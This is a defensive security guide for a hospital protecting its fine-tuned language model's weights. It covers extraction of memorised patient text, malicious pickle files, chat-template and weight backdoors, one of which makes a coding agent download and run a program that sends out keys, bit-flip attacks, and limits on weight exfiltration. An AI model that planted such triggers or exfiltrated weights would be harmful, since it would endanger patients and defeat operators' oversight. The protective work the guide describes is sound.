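Each p is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token. When they ran the same test on books published after the models' training, almost nothing passed except copyright notices and popular quotations.

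A thief who has the weights can get all 50 probabilities by running the model over the passage once. The thief can therefore find the most promising passages without generating thousands of answers.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model the same size as the hospital's, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large collection of books in its training data. But the rate varied enormously between books. The table gives the share of each book's text in passages with a probability of at least 1%.

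| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

The rate was low elsewhere partly because models can't memorise everything in a very large training set. They tend to memorise text that appears in it many times, such as famous quotations. Smaller models generally memorised less, and developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. Lengthening the opening from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share of *Beloved* extracted from Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, so a low rate can also mean that the tester supplied too little text.

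None of these rates transfers directly to the hospital's model. Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of documents several times, which encourages memorisation, but a short run may leave little trace of any one letter. Suppose the hospital used 200,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or a million passages of 100 tokens. A rate of 0.6% would then mean 6,000 extractable passages. The damage would depend on whether those passages were all standard advice about wound care or included, for example, one patient's entire psychiatric history.

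A thief also needs some opening text to prompt the model with. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody would realistically copy a book by supplying half of it in 50-token pieces. Opening text is easier to supply for clinical letters, because many begin with the same headings. Someone looking for a particular patient may already know the name, date of birth and consultant, which could be enough for a prompt.

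The hospital has the original letters, so it can measure its own rate before anyone steals the model:

1. Take a sample of letters from the training set and a similar sample that the model has never seen.
2. Calculate the probability of each passage, using both short and long openings.
3. Set aside passages that also score highly in the unseen letters, since these are probably standard wording.
4. Read the remaining passages for names, dates and diagnoses.

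The adapter needs the same test if the group trained it on patient letters. Its 0.4 GB file is small for a model, but a plain text file of that size could hold more than 100,000 letters of 3 KB each. Weights store text much less efficiently, but a few complete letters would be enough to cause harm.

Tampering can make this kind of disclosure worse. Some downloaded models include program code that the fine-tuning job runs. If that code is malicious, it can make the model memorise secrets from the hospital's data, so that an outsider can later extract them with ordinary questions. Keeping the letters on the premises doesn't prevent this, because the secrets leave through the model's answers.

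### When stolen weights count as personal data

Under European law, stealing a model can count as a leak of personal data even if no patient records are stolen. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The model's weights may contain information about people in mathematical form, which counts as personal data if someone could extract it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

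A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that the data could appear in answers to queries, whether or not the user intended it. As the *Harry Potter* result illustrates, a model with a low average extraction rate can still reproduce one document in full. The patient in that document is entitled to the same protection as everyone else, so an average rate can't establish that a model is anonymous.

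The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. This weakens the common defence that the service filters personal details out of its answers, because a thief with the weights doesn't use the service. Under the opinion, an internal model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one. The hospital should be cautious about relying on this, since a theft would give unknown people with unknown methods access to its internal model.

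The EDPB would automatically rule out treating the hospital's model as anonymous if the hospital had built it to answer questions about named patients from its training data. For other models, the authorities decide case by case whether the model is anonymous, and they look at the owner's documentation. The hospital should therefore keep the results of its extraction test and a record of how it removed names and duplicates before training.

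If the model isn't anonymous, copying it exposes health data and may require the hospital to notify the authorities and patients. Theft of an anonymous model still loses the hospital a valuable file, but doesn't expose its patients' data. The EDPB's opinion guides authorities and does not bind courts, so the hospital should get its own legal advice before a theft puts it under time pressure.

### Files that run code when a server loads them

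An attacker can tamper with a weight artifact by adding program code to it, editing its template or configuration, or changing the weights. Each change leaves different traces, so a scanner built to find one may miss the others.

An altered model file does damage most quickly when it contains malicious program code. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was presented as a language model but contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file. Loading the file gave the attacker a remote command line on the user's machine. The repository recorded 108 downloads in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished when the malware was discovered.

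A careful user might have noticed that 10 KB is far too small for a language model, but a file that also holds working weights would be a plausible size. Help Net Security reports on research in which F5 Labs warns against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety.

An attacker who ran such commands on one of the hospital's GPU servers could steal the fine-tuned model. On the training machine, the attacker could also access the patient letters.

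Safetensors files remove this route. Other formats that don't contain commands are also safer than pickle, but the programs that read them may have flaws. For example, the Ollama memory leak that Cyera disclosed involves malicious files in GGUF, a popular format that packs a quantized model into one file. The serving software therefore still needs updates, even when the model format is safe.

The hospital should accept only safetensors files for production. If a model it needs exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it on a machine that has no network connection, no patient data and no other models. Conversion removes any commands in the pickle file but does not verify that the weights are genuine.

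### Altered templates and configuration

A chat template is a small program that runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor by editing only this part of the artifact, without changing the weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. When a user's message contained the trigger phrase, the template added secret instructions ahead of the operator's own.

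Tests of the method covered 18 models from seven families and four serving programs. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, but without it there was no measurable loss of quality. In 3,868 test runs with agents (models that can use software tools), the edited templates got past every defence against malicious instructions that the benchmarks offered. Those defences examine input from users and documents, but the template puts its instructions directly into the prompt. Hugging Face's automated scans also missed the edited files.

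A person can still find this kind of change easily by comparing the template with the approved version, which would show all of the fewer than ten lines of readable text that the backdoor added. Without that comparison, the change is easy to miss because templates can run to hundreds of lines, and a GGUF file stores the template in the same binary file as the weights. The hospital's template is easier to read because it is a separate text file next to the safetensors files, but a hash check that covers only the large weight files won't detect an edit to it.

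Configuration files need the same check. In some model libraries, the configuration can name code for the loader to run, so a one-line edit can make the loader execute an attacker's commands even if the weights are harmless safetensors files.

The hospital can roughly estimate the harm from a backdoor like this. Suppose staff ask 4,000 questions a day and the trigger is the name of a drug that appears in 0.5% of them. If nobody notices the change for 30 days, and accuracy falls as far as it did in the experiment:

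- 4,000 × 0.005 × 30 = 600 affected answers
- 600 × (0.90 − 0.15) = 450 additional wrong answers

Only one question in 200 is affected, so staff may mistake the errors for ordinary model mistakes. The hospital would then have to find out which of the 450 affected answers anyone acted on. It can do this only if it keeps the questions and answers.

### Altered weights

Backdoors in the weights are harder to find because there is no suspicious text or code to read. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them from malware in model files, which conventional scanners look for. A backdoored model has learned to behave differently when its input contains a trigger, and it doesn't execute malicious code when it loads.

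*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, from October 2026, describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery built an altered model to see how much work it took. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 500 normal examples and 125 altered ones, then connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made the agent download and run a program that sent out the project's passwords and keys. The experiment cost less than $50.

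The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model chose the correct action on all 50 ordinary prompts. An even smaller intervention, altering 15 of 1,500 examples, worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The trigger succeeded 75–98% of the time, and accuracy on normal tasks stayed at 99–100%. The model contained only the address of the harmful program, so an attacker could change what the program did months after the hospital had tested and approved the file.

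Even if a model makes no errors on fifty prompts, its true error rate on ordinary prompts could be as high as about 6%. A larger test of ordinary prompts would not help much, because it would still be unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger were any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 32 years.

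ProjectDiscovery trained the backdoor as an adapter and then merged it into the model. An attacker who can replace the hospital's 0.4 GB adapter could use the same approach without touching the 140 GB model. The method isn't limited to one model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tested five open-weight models of different designs and found it simple to make such models insert malicious code into chosen software projects.

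An attacker may need to change only a tiny part of the file. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a built-in memory, which consists of a large table of learned values and a small set of weights that control how strongly each value affects the answer. The first experiments used a 14.2-million-parameter model, small enough to examine in detail. The backdoor in that model succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated wrongly on 0.1% of inputs without it. Restoring the original memory values or blocking the memory's output cut success to at most 0.32%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory.

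They then tried the method on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter open-weight model. They changed 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, and trained a separate version for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. The figures measure how often the model gave a genuinely harmful answer.

| Version and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
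| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

On a safety test without the trigger phrase, the altered model would have scored as well as the original, or slightly better. On 100 factual questions, it scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap that could easily be chance. The backdoor failed on many requests even with the trigger, but an attacker who knows the phrase can try again.

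Comparing the files with a list that the publisher had signed did catch the change. The check accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. It had to cover the right files, because Fogel and colleagues left the memory table untouched and a check of the table alone would have passed. Signing protects the hospital from changes made after release. It can't help if the publisher signed a model that was already malicious, so the hospital still has to decide which publishers to trust.

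Scanners that look for backdoors in weights, such as the one Microsoft announced in February 2026, may reduce that remaining risk. The hospital could scan a base model before fine-tuning it, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, since attackers can choose triggers and behaviours that the scanner's designers did not anticipate.

Some harmful changes are accidents. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, according to Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks. The hospital's own engineer could accidentally weaken them when making a 4-bit version. A signature would not reveal the problem, because the engineer is authorised to make the file. The hospital therefore needs to repeat its safety tests after each conversion.

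### Bit flips in GPU memory

A Rowhammer attack can alter weights in GPU memory and, like SGLang's weight-update functions, leaves the stored file intact. The attacker's program reads certain rows of memory so quickly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows, turning some stored 0s into 1s or the reverse.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

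Flipping one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. In the 16-bit format used in the experiment, some bits hold a number's digits and others hold its scale. Flipping the highest scale bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A value that large can dominate the rest of the calculation.

For the attack to work, the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and the GPU's error correction (ECC) had to be off. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which was enough to stop the attacks known at the time.

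ECC is no longer enough to protect these GPUs against bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation models with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. ECC corrects one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but three can corrupt data without being detected. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until a reset or reboot.

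The attackers also gained administrator rights on the machine with ECC on. Three earlier attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had done this with ECC off. Administrator rights matter more to a defender than the damaged weights, because an administrator can copy the model or install a backdoor that is harder to notice, whereas a bit flip that ruins every answer is easy to notice, and reloading the model from its intact file repairs it.

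The hospital's risk is lower than these results suggest. All the attacks were on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. A model of this size calls for 80 GB, which is available on GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and those use a different type of memory called HBM. Laboratory tests have produced bit flips in an older generation of HBM, so it isn't immune. But an attacker would need to run a program on the hospital's GPUs, and an intruder who can run code with the serving program's permissions has easier ways to change the weights.

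The risk rises if the hospital lets researchers run their own programs on the GPUs that serve the clinical model. The hospital should run research programs and the clinical model on separate machines, leave ECC on, and watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise could mean an attack or failing hardware. Asking the model a short set of questions with known answers every hour would catch severe damage that a file check misses.

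### Ranking the hospital's files

The hospital can now rank its files by how much damage each loss would cause. The table is based on the assumptions that the extraction test found some patient text in the fine-tuned model and that the group trained the adapter on a smaller set of letters from one department. Rank 1 is the most damaging.

| Artifact | Rank if copied | Reason | Rank if changed | Reason |
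|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, live files | 1 (tie) | Patient text and the cost of training | 1 | All four servers load it |
| Public base model in the registry | 7 | Anyone can download it | 2 | Every later fine-tune could inherit the change |
| Adapter, live file | 5 | Text from fewer patients | 3 | Affects every answer that uses it |
| Chat template and configuration | 6 | Reveals the hospital's instructions | 4 | Affects every answer, but a text comparison reveals the edit |
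| Fine-tuned model in backups | 1 (tie) | Same contents as the live files | 5 | Harmful only after a restore |
| Late training checkpoint | 1 (tie) | Nearly the same weights | 6 | Harmful only if training resumes from it |
| 4-bit test version | 4 | Slightly worse copy of the same model | 7 | No server loads it |

The files rank differently for theft and for tampering because the damage from a stolen copy depends on what the file contains, while the damage from an altered one depends on who will load it. The live model, its backup and a late checkpoint contain almost the same information, so a thief gains about as much from any of them. But of the three, only an altered live model would reach staff at the next restart.

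The public base model moves furthest in the ranking, from last place to second. It contains nothing confidential, so the hospital can let all its data staff read it. But if somebody adds a backdoor before the next fine-tuning run, the hospital could build its clinical model on the altered base, miss the backdoor because its tests don't include the trigger, and sign the result as genuine. Later file checks would confirm that the backdoored model matches the approved version. The base ranks below the live model only because the change has no effect until the next release and fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor.

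Tampering with a backup ranks low only while the live files are sound. If the hospital discovers an altered model and restores it from a backup that the same intruder has changed, it will again be running an altered model while everyone believes the problem is fixed.

If the extraction test finds no patient text, a stolen copy of the hospital's fine-tune would do much less damage, and tampering would become the main concern. Other organisations will rank the risks differently. A vendor with a proprietary model would rank theft above tampering for every file that holds its weights, including the 4-bit version on an engineer's workstation.

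## Restrict who and what can reach the files

The hospital group should first remove the old project group's access, which lets its 60 members copy and replace the live model. It can then rebuild access from scratch in the order below.

| Step | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Make one service account the only reader | Theft by staff or by other programs |
| 2. Make a separate publishing account the only writer | Tampering by staff, scripts or a hijacked server |
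| 3. End standing human access | Theft and tampering with an engineer's stolen password |
| 4. Mount the folder read-only | Tampering through a hijacked serving program |
| 5. Run the container without root or spare privileges | An intruder in the serving program becoming the server's administrator |
| 6. Put storage on its own network | Theft and tampering from other machines |
| 7. Require two people to approve an export | Theft by one insider |
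| 8. Control ports and drives | Theft by carrying the files out |
| 9. Log every read | Theft that nobody notices or that the thief later denies |

Most of this advice has been given before. In April 2024 the NSA and its partners recommended isolating weight storage in a highly restricted zone, setting firewalls to allow only listed connections, and having administrators work from dedicated machines. A month later RAND (2024) advised AI developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access. RAND found that none of its priority measures was widely used.

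New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries issued the current guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, in March 2026. It covers the whole AI supply chain and has little on weight files, but it calls for network segmentation, logging and least privilege (giving software only the permissions its task requires). It also refers readers to the 2024 guide, which is more specific about weights.

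RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) goes much further. It sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, designed to be introduced over six to 12 months. A hospital with two infrastructure engineers is unlikely to manage all 262, so the nine steps above are a sensible place to begin.

### Accounts for reading and writing

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The hospital creates one for the serving program, blocks it from logging in at a keyboard, and gives it these permissions on the live folder:

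| | Publishing account | Serving account | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder (Linux mode 750) | List, create, rename, delete | List and enter | Nothing |
| Files (Linux mode 640) | Read and write | Read | Nothing |

The serving account can't create, rename or delete anything in the folder, so it can't swap one file for another. The publishing account can read as well as write because it has to check its own copy. This adds little risk, since the account already handles the same files in the registry.

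The nightly backup program doesn't need read access to the live folder if the release process backs up each version of the weights once from the registry. The weights change only at a release, so the hospital's fourteen backups are mostly copies of the same 140.4 GB and take up almost 2 TB in all.

NFS, a common way to share folders between Linux machines, traditionally accepts whatever account identity the connecting machine sends, so an administrator of any machine that may connect can pose as the serving account. The hospital should accept NFS connections only from the four GPU servers and the release machine. It should also turn on Kerberos, which requires accounts to prove their identity with cryptographic tickets. If each server has its own Kerberos key, the storage log can record which server read a file.

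The release process uses the publishing account, which does not exist on the GPU servers. The account writes each version to a new folder, which the storage system then locks, so any later change to that folder is suspicious. Because each version has its own folder, the hospital can return to the previous one by changing one setting. A second person should approve each release so that the engineer who trained the model cannot put an altered version into service alone.

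SitePoint recommends separate roles for people who use the model, engineers who edit its prompts, administrators who deploy its weights, and auditors who can read the logs but not run the model. The chat template is in the same folder as the weights, so prompt engineers who can write to that folder can also replace the weights. The hospital can avoid this by sending template changes through the release process, although small edits will then take longer.

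If the hospital connects the model to software tools, those tools need a separate account that can't access the weight folder. US and allied agencies recommended this kind of least-privilege access for AI agents in May 2026, according to GovConExec.

With these accounts in place, nobody needs permanent permission to open the weights. An engineer who has to investigate a fault can request access for an hour. Anthropic described a system like this in May 2025, in which an employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. On most days, an engineer's stolen password therefore gives an intruder no access to the weights.

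The approver doesn't have to be an engineer, which helps when one of the hospital's two engineers is on leave. An on-call security manager can check that the request matches an open fault report. Because clinical staff rely on the model, the hospital also needs an emergency account that works without approval and alerts the security manager whenever somebody uses it.

### The mount and the container

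A mount makes a storage folder available on a server. A read-only mount stops a hijacked serving program from changing the stored weights, but not from copying them.

The hospital can make the folder read-only on each GPU server, on the storage system, or on both. The storage system's rule is more important because a GPU server's administrator can undo that server's own setting with one command, but can't undo a rule on the storage system that refuses all changes from GPU servers.

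Serving software sometimes fails when the model folder is read-only because it tries to save compiled code or temporary files there. An engineer in a hurry may then make the folder writable again. Giving the software a separate scratch folder with no weights in it allows the model folder to stay read-only.

SitePoint publishes an example container configuration for vLLM, the hospital's serving program. Its main settings are useful on any server that runs models in containers:

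| Setting | What it makes harder for an intruder |
|---|---|
| Run as an ordinary user instead of root | Starting with administrator rights inside the container |
| Drop Linux capabilities, the separate powers that make up administrator rights | Mounting disks or debugging other programs |
| Forbid new privileges | Gaining rights by launching another program |
| Filter requests to the kernel (seccomp) | Reaching rarely used kernel functions that may have flaws |
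| Make the container's system files read-only | Installing tools or altering the serving software |
| Assign specific GPUs | Reaching GPUs that run other work |

SitePoint's example keeps one capability, which lets a program raise its own processor priority, but SitePoint advises removing it if the serving program works without it. SitePoint also warns that blocking programs in the temporary folder from running can stop GPU code from compiling, so the hospital should test that setting first. The hospital shouldn't copy the whole example, because it specifies vLLM 0.4.2, which is far older than the hospital's 0.19, and assigns only one GPU, which is too few for a 140 GB model.

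It also helps to switch off crash dumps for the serving program, since they can leave new copies of the weights in dump folders. Docker's control socket should stay out of the container, because an intruder could use it to start a second container with the host's whole disk attached. An intruder can still escape to the host through a flaw in the container software, so the hospital needs barriers outside the server too.

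### Separate networks for storage, requests and management

If everything in the hospital shares one network, malware on a receptionist's computer can try to log in to the storage system directly. The hospital should put the storage system, the four GPU servers and the release machine on a separate network with no route to the offices or the internet.

Administrators' connections also need a separate network. Most servers contain a management controller, a small extra computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when it is switched off. Anyone who can log in to the controller can often start the server from a different operating system and bypass the original system's permissions. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend giving management networks their own authentication and auditing, which prevents a stolen office password from working there.

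Users' questions reach the servers through a gateway, which checks each login and passes on only requests for answers, keeping users away from functions that load, send or replace weights. SitePoint recommends mutual TLS between the gateway and the servers, so that each side proves its identity with a certificate. An intruder in the gateway could still reach the weights by using the gateway's valid certificate, although SitePoint argues that mutual TLS prevents this. The servers therefore also have to refuse requests for the weight functions, whoever sends them.

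The GPU servers are the weak point because they connect to all of these networks. An intruder who takes over the serving program can read the weights from storage and send them out over the request network. A firewall outside the servers should block every connection a server tries to start, except to a few internal addresses for logs and updates.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes stricter separation, including hardware links that carry data in only one direction. That design is intended to defend models against the most advanced states, and few hospitals could justify it. Even with the firewall, weights could leave the hospital's servers disguised as answers to an accomplice's questions. The hospital can slow this by limiting how much data leaves in a day.

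### How long the weights take to leave

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024) proposed limiting outgoing data. Model weights are large compared with text answers, so an organisation might be able to set a cap that allows normal use but makes copying a model impractical. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

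The time a file takes to leave depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

- seconds = gigabytes × 8 ÷ gigabits per second
- 140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a 1 GB daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| 4-bit version | 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 35 days |
| Version with 1.15 bits per weight | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 10 days |
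| Differences from the public base, 1 bit per weight | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 9 days |
| Adapter | 0.4 GB | 3 seconds | Less than one day |

Suppose the hospital's model writes 10 million tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 40 MB of text, or 4% of the limit. At that rate, the answers would take 3,500 days, almost ten years, to add up to the size of the model. A daily limit protects large AI companies much less because they send out far more text. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit high enough for a day's answers would also let someone send out a whole model in a day.

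The 40 MB excludes the formatting around the text. Many services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, in a message with perhaps 200 bytes of formatting. Ten million such messages come to about 2 GB, which would exceed the limit. Sending one message for every ten tokens, as Redwood Research suggests, reduces the total to about 240 MB. The hospital should measure its real traffic for a few weeks before setting a limit.

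The limit also has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all four servers. If each server may send 1 GB a day, a thief who controls all of them can take a quarter of the model from each and finish in 35 days. The limit should be enforced on a firewall or switch that the GPU servers' administrators don't control.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights more than anyone would for normal use. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They grouped similar pieces of the weights and replaced each piece with a reference to a typical one from its group, which reduced the model to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired the damage by training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against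 56.5% for the original.

The results were worse for a model with 7 billion weights, which fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although Brown and colleagues used much less training to repair it. They also compressed Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per weight, which would bring a model of the hospital's size under 1 GB. They measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the model's answers. The hospital shouldn't assume a thief could do this, but planning around 10 days would be safer than planning around 140.

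A daily limit mainly gives the hospital time to notice the theft, so it achieves little unless somebody watches the traffic. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which a thief's chance of finishing is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 0.1%, the thief has an 87% chance of getting the full 140 GB out. If p is 5%, the chance falls to less than one in 1,000, but it is still 17% for the 4-bit version and 60% for a 10 GB version.

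Theft is fairly easy to spot in outbound traffic when normal traffic is only 240 MB a day, because a thief who used the rest of the limit would quadruple it. A careful thief might add just 50 MB a day, which could look like the normal increase in a busy week. At that rate, stealing the 140 GB model would take almost eight years, but stealing the adapter would take eight days.

A volume limit can't protect the adapter, because at 0.4 GB it fits within one day's allowance. An attacker could copy it out in three seconds. Even if the hospital spread the allowance evenly over the day, at about 93 kilobits per second, the copy would take under ten hours.

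The limit also protects the fine-tuned model less well than its size suggests, because the hospital started from a public base model. A thief can download the base and steal only the differences. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight slightly, so a thief can capture much of the change with just one bit per weight, recording whether it went up or down. If the hospital trained an adapter and merged it into the base, the differences may compress to roughly the adapter's size. The differences also contain what the hospital most wants to protect, including any patient text the model memorised.

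A limit on outbound data is therefore most useful for a large model that isn't built on a public one, and against intruders who can reach it only over the network. Anthropic uses such limits. In 2025 it called them preliminary, but said that introducing them had already helped it understand how data left its systems. An intruder can also leak weights slowly by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking those answers can slow the leak by a further factor of more than 200.

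### Exports and physical drives

A 1 GB limit also blocks the hospital's own large transfers. Sending the full model to a sister site would take 140 days. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, accepts this consequence. It requires any transfer above its network limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

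The hospital can use a simpler version of the same procedure:

1. The person who wants the export names the model version, the recipient and the reason.
2. A second person approves that request from their own computer with a security key.
3. An export program copies the files from the registry to an encrypted drive and records the drive's serial number. No person handles the unencrypted files.
4. The recipient confirms that the drive has arrived, and the hospital adds the new copy to its inventory.

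Requiring a second person to approve each export prevents an insider from completing one alone, but it doesn't stop two insiders who cooperate. Approval can also become a formality if the second person receives several requests a week and never refuses one. Exports of a clinical model should be rare enough for the approver to call the recipient each time.

An insider who plugs in a drive avoids both the approval procedure and the network limit. The NSA and its partners recommend disabling hardware communication features that a server doesn't need. For the hospital, that means disabling both USB storage and booting from external drives in the server's firmware, and protecting those settings with a password. A rule in the operating system stops ordinary staff from using a drive, but an administrator can turn it off. Unused ports on the storage network's switch should also be disabled, or somebody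 could connect a laptop to one.

Someone who can open the server can remove a drive without using any port. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) includes badge systems, guards and surveillance among its controls for weights. The hospital probably has all of these at its entrances, but contractors may still reach the server room unaccompanied. Locked cabinets and an escort for visitors cost little. The hospital should also negotiate a warranty that lets it keep failed drives.

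### Reading the logs

SitePoint recommends logging every read of the weight files. In practice, the log should record the time, account, program and file each time a program opens a weight file. Logging each block of data the program then reads would create too many entries to be useful.

A GPU server reads the 140.4 GB of weight files when it starts and doesn't need them again until the next start. If all four servers restart once a month, the storage system should send them about 562 GB of weights that month. A total of 702 GB would mean either an extra restart or an extra copy.

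| Sign | Innocent cause to rule out | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The serving account reads the files outside a planned restart | Automatic restart after a crash | An intruder copying the files under that account |
| A new program opens the files | Antivirus or search software | Somebody packing or compressing the weights |
| The storage system sends much more data than usual | A new release or a disk repair | Copying to another machine |
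| Small reads occur every night | A scheduled job | Slow copying to avoid an alert |
| Outgoing traffic rises but the number of questions doesn't | Longer answers after an update | Weights leaving through the gateway |
| The storage system refuses an attempt to open the folder | A badly configured program | Somebody testing their access |

The hospital should compare these signs with the release calendar and the servers' start times. Otherwise, the antivirus program will trigger an alert every week, and staff will learn to ignore the alerts. It is better to scan each version before release and give the scanner no access to the live folder.

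The GPU server's log and the storage system's log can each miss a theft. After a restart, the operating system may keep the files in main memory, so a program that copies them from there creates an entry in the server's log but little or no storage traffic. An intruder using a different machine creates storage traffic but no entry on the GPU server. If the intruder has hijacked the serving program, the weights are already in its memory, so neither log will contain a new read and only the outgoing traffic might reveal the theft.

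Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that help detect intruders. The hospital could create a folder named like its next release and fill it with random numbers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the folder, so even a single read justifies a phone call at night.

Each server should immediately send its log entries to another system, and someone other than the servers' administrators should review them. Whoever receives an alert needs the authority to start the hospital's incident plan.

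### What an administrator or kernel-level intruder can still do

The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces file permissions, container restrictions and local logging, so anyone who controls it can bypass them. A server's administrator normally has this control, and an intruder can gain it through a flaw in the kernel or an escape from a container.

| Control | After an intruder takes over one GPU server's kernel |
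|---|---|
| File permissions | The intruder reads the files as the serving account |
| Read-only mount on the server | The intruder can undo it |
| Read-only rule on the storage system | Still works |
| Container restrictions | No longer work |
| Firewall and daily limit outside the server | Still work |
| Read log on the server | The intruder can stop or falsify new entries |
| Copies of earlier log entries on another system | Still intact |
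| Read log on the storage system | Still records reads, but under the serving account's name |

The intruder can also copy or change the weights in that server's memory. They can't change the shared files that the other three servers load, and they can't send more than the daily limit through the firewall.

These remaining barriers depend on separate administrators. If the same two engineers manage the GPU servers, the storage system, the firewall and the logs, an intruder who takes over one engineer's computer may be able to switch off everything in the table. A small hospital could ask its network team to run the firewall and pay an outside provider to keep the logs.

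The permissions and mounts in this arrangement don't restrict the storage administrator, who can also turn off the storage log. The hospital needs encryption and signature checks to guard against that person.

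## Encrypt the weights and manage the keys

If the hospital group's release process encrypts the weights before writing them to shared storage, neither the storage administrator nor someone who steals a backup can read them without the key. The hospital group then has to guard the 32-byte key as carefully as the 140 GB model and deliver it to four servers every time they restart.

### Disk, file and tensor encryption

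Disk encryption works below the file system. The drive or the operating system encrypts each sector, typically 4,096 bytes, when writing it and decrypts it when reading it. Once the disk is unlocked, any program with permission to read a file gets it unencrypted.

File encryption keeps a weight file unreadable wherever someone copies it. Tensor encryption encrypts each tensor (a single table of weights) separately and leaves the file's index readable, so software can find and decrypt one tensor without decrypting the others, which number several hundred in a 70-billion-parameter model.

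| Who gets the data | Disk encryption | File encryption | Tensor encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who removes a drive | Unreadable | Unreadable | Only the index is readable |
| Storage administrator of a running system | Readable | Unreadable | Only the index is readable |
| Employee who copies the shared folder | Readable | Unreadable | Only the index is readable |
| Thief who takes a backup | Readable, unless the backup has its own encryption | Unreadable | Only the index is readable |
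| Intruder in the serving program, or administrator of a GPU server | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Tensor encryption doesn't cover the configuration, tokenizer and chat template because they are separate files. The template reveals the hospital's instructions to the model, so the hospital may want to encrypt that whole file.

Disk encryption is still worth having on every server. It adds little overhead and covers caches, swap and crash dumps that are easily overlooked, so a drive returned under warranty is unreadable. The hospital should also use file or tensor encryption for the fine-tuned model and the adapter, but the public base model doesn't need it.

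### Why disk encryption does not detect changes

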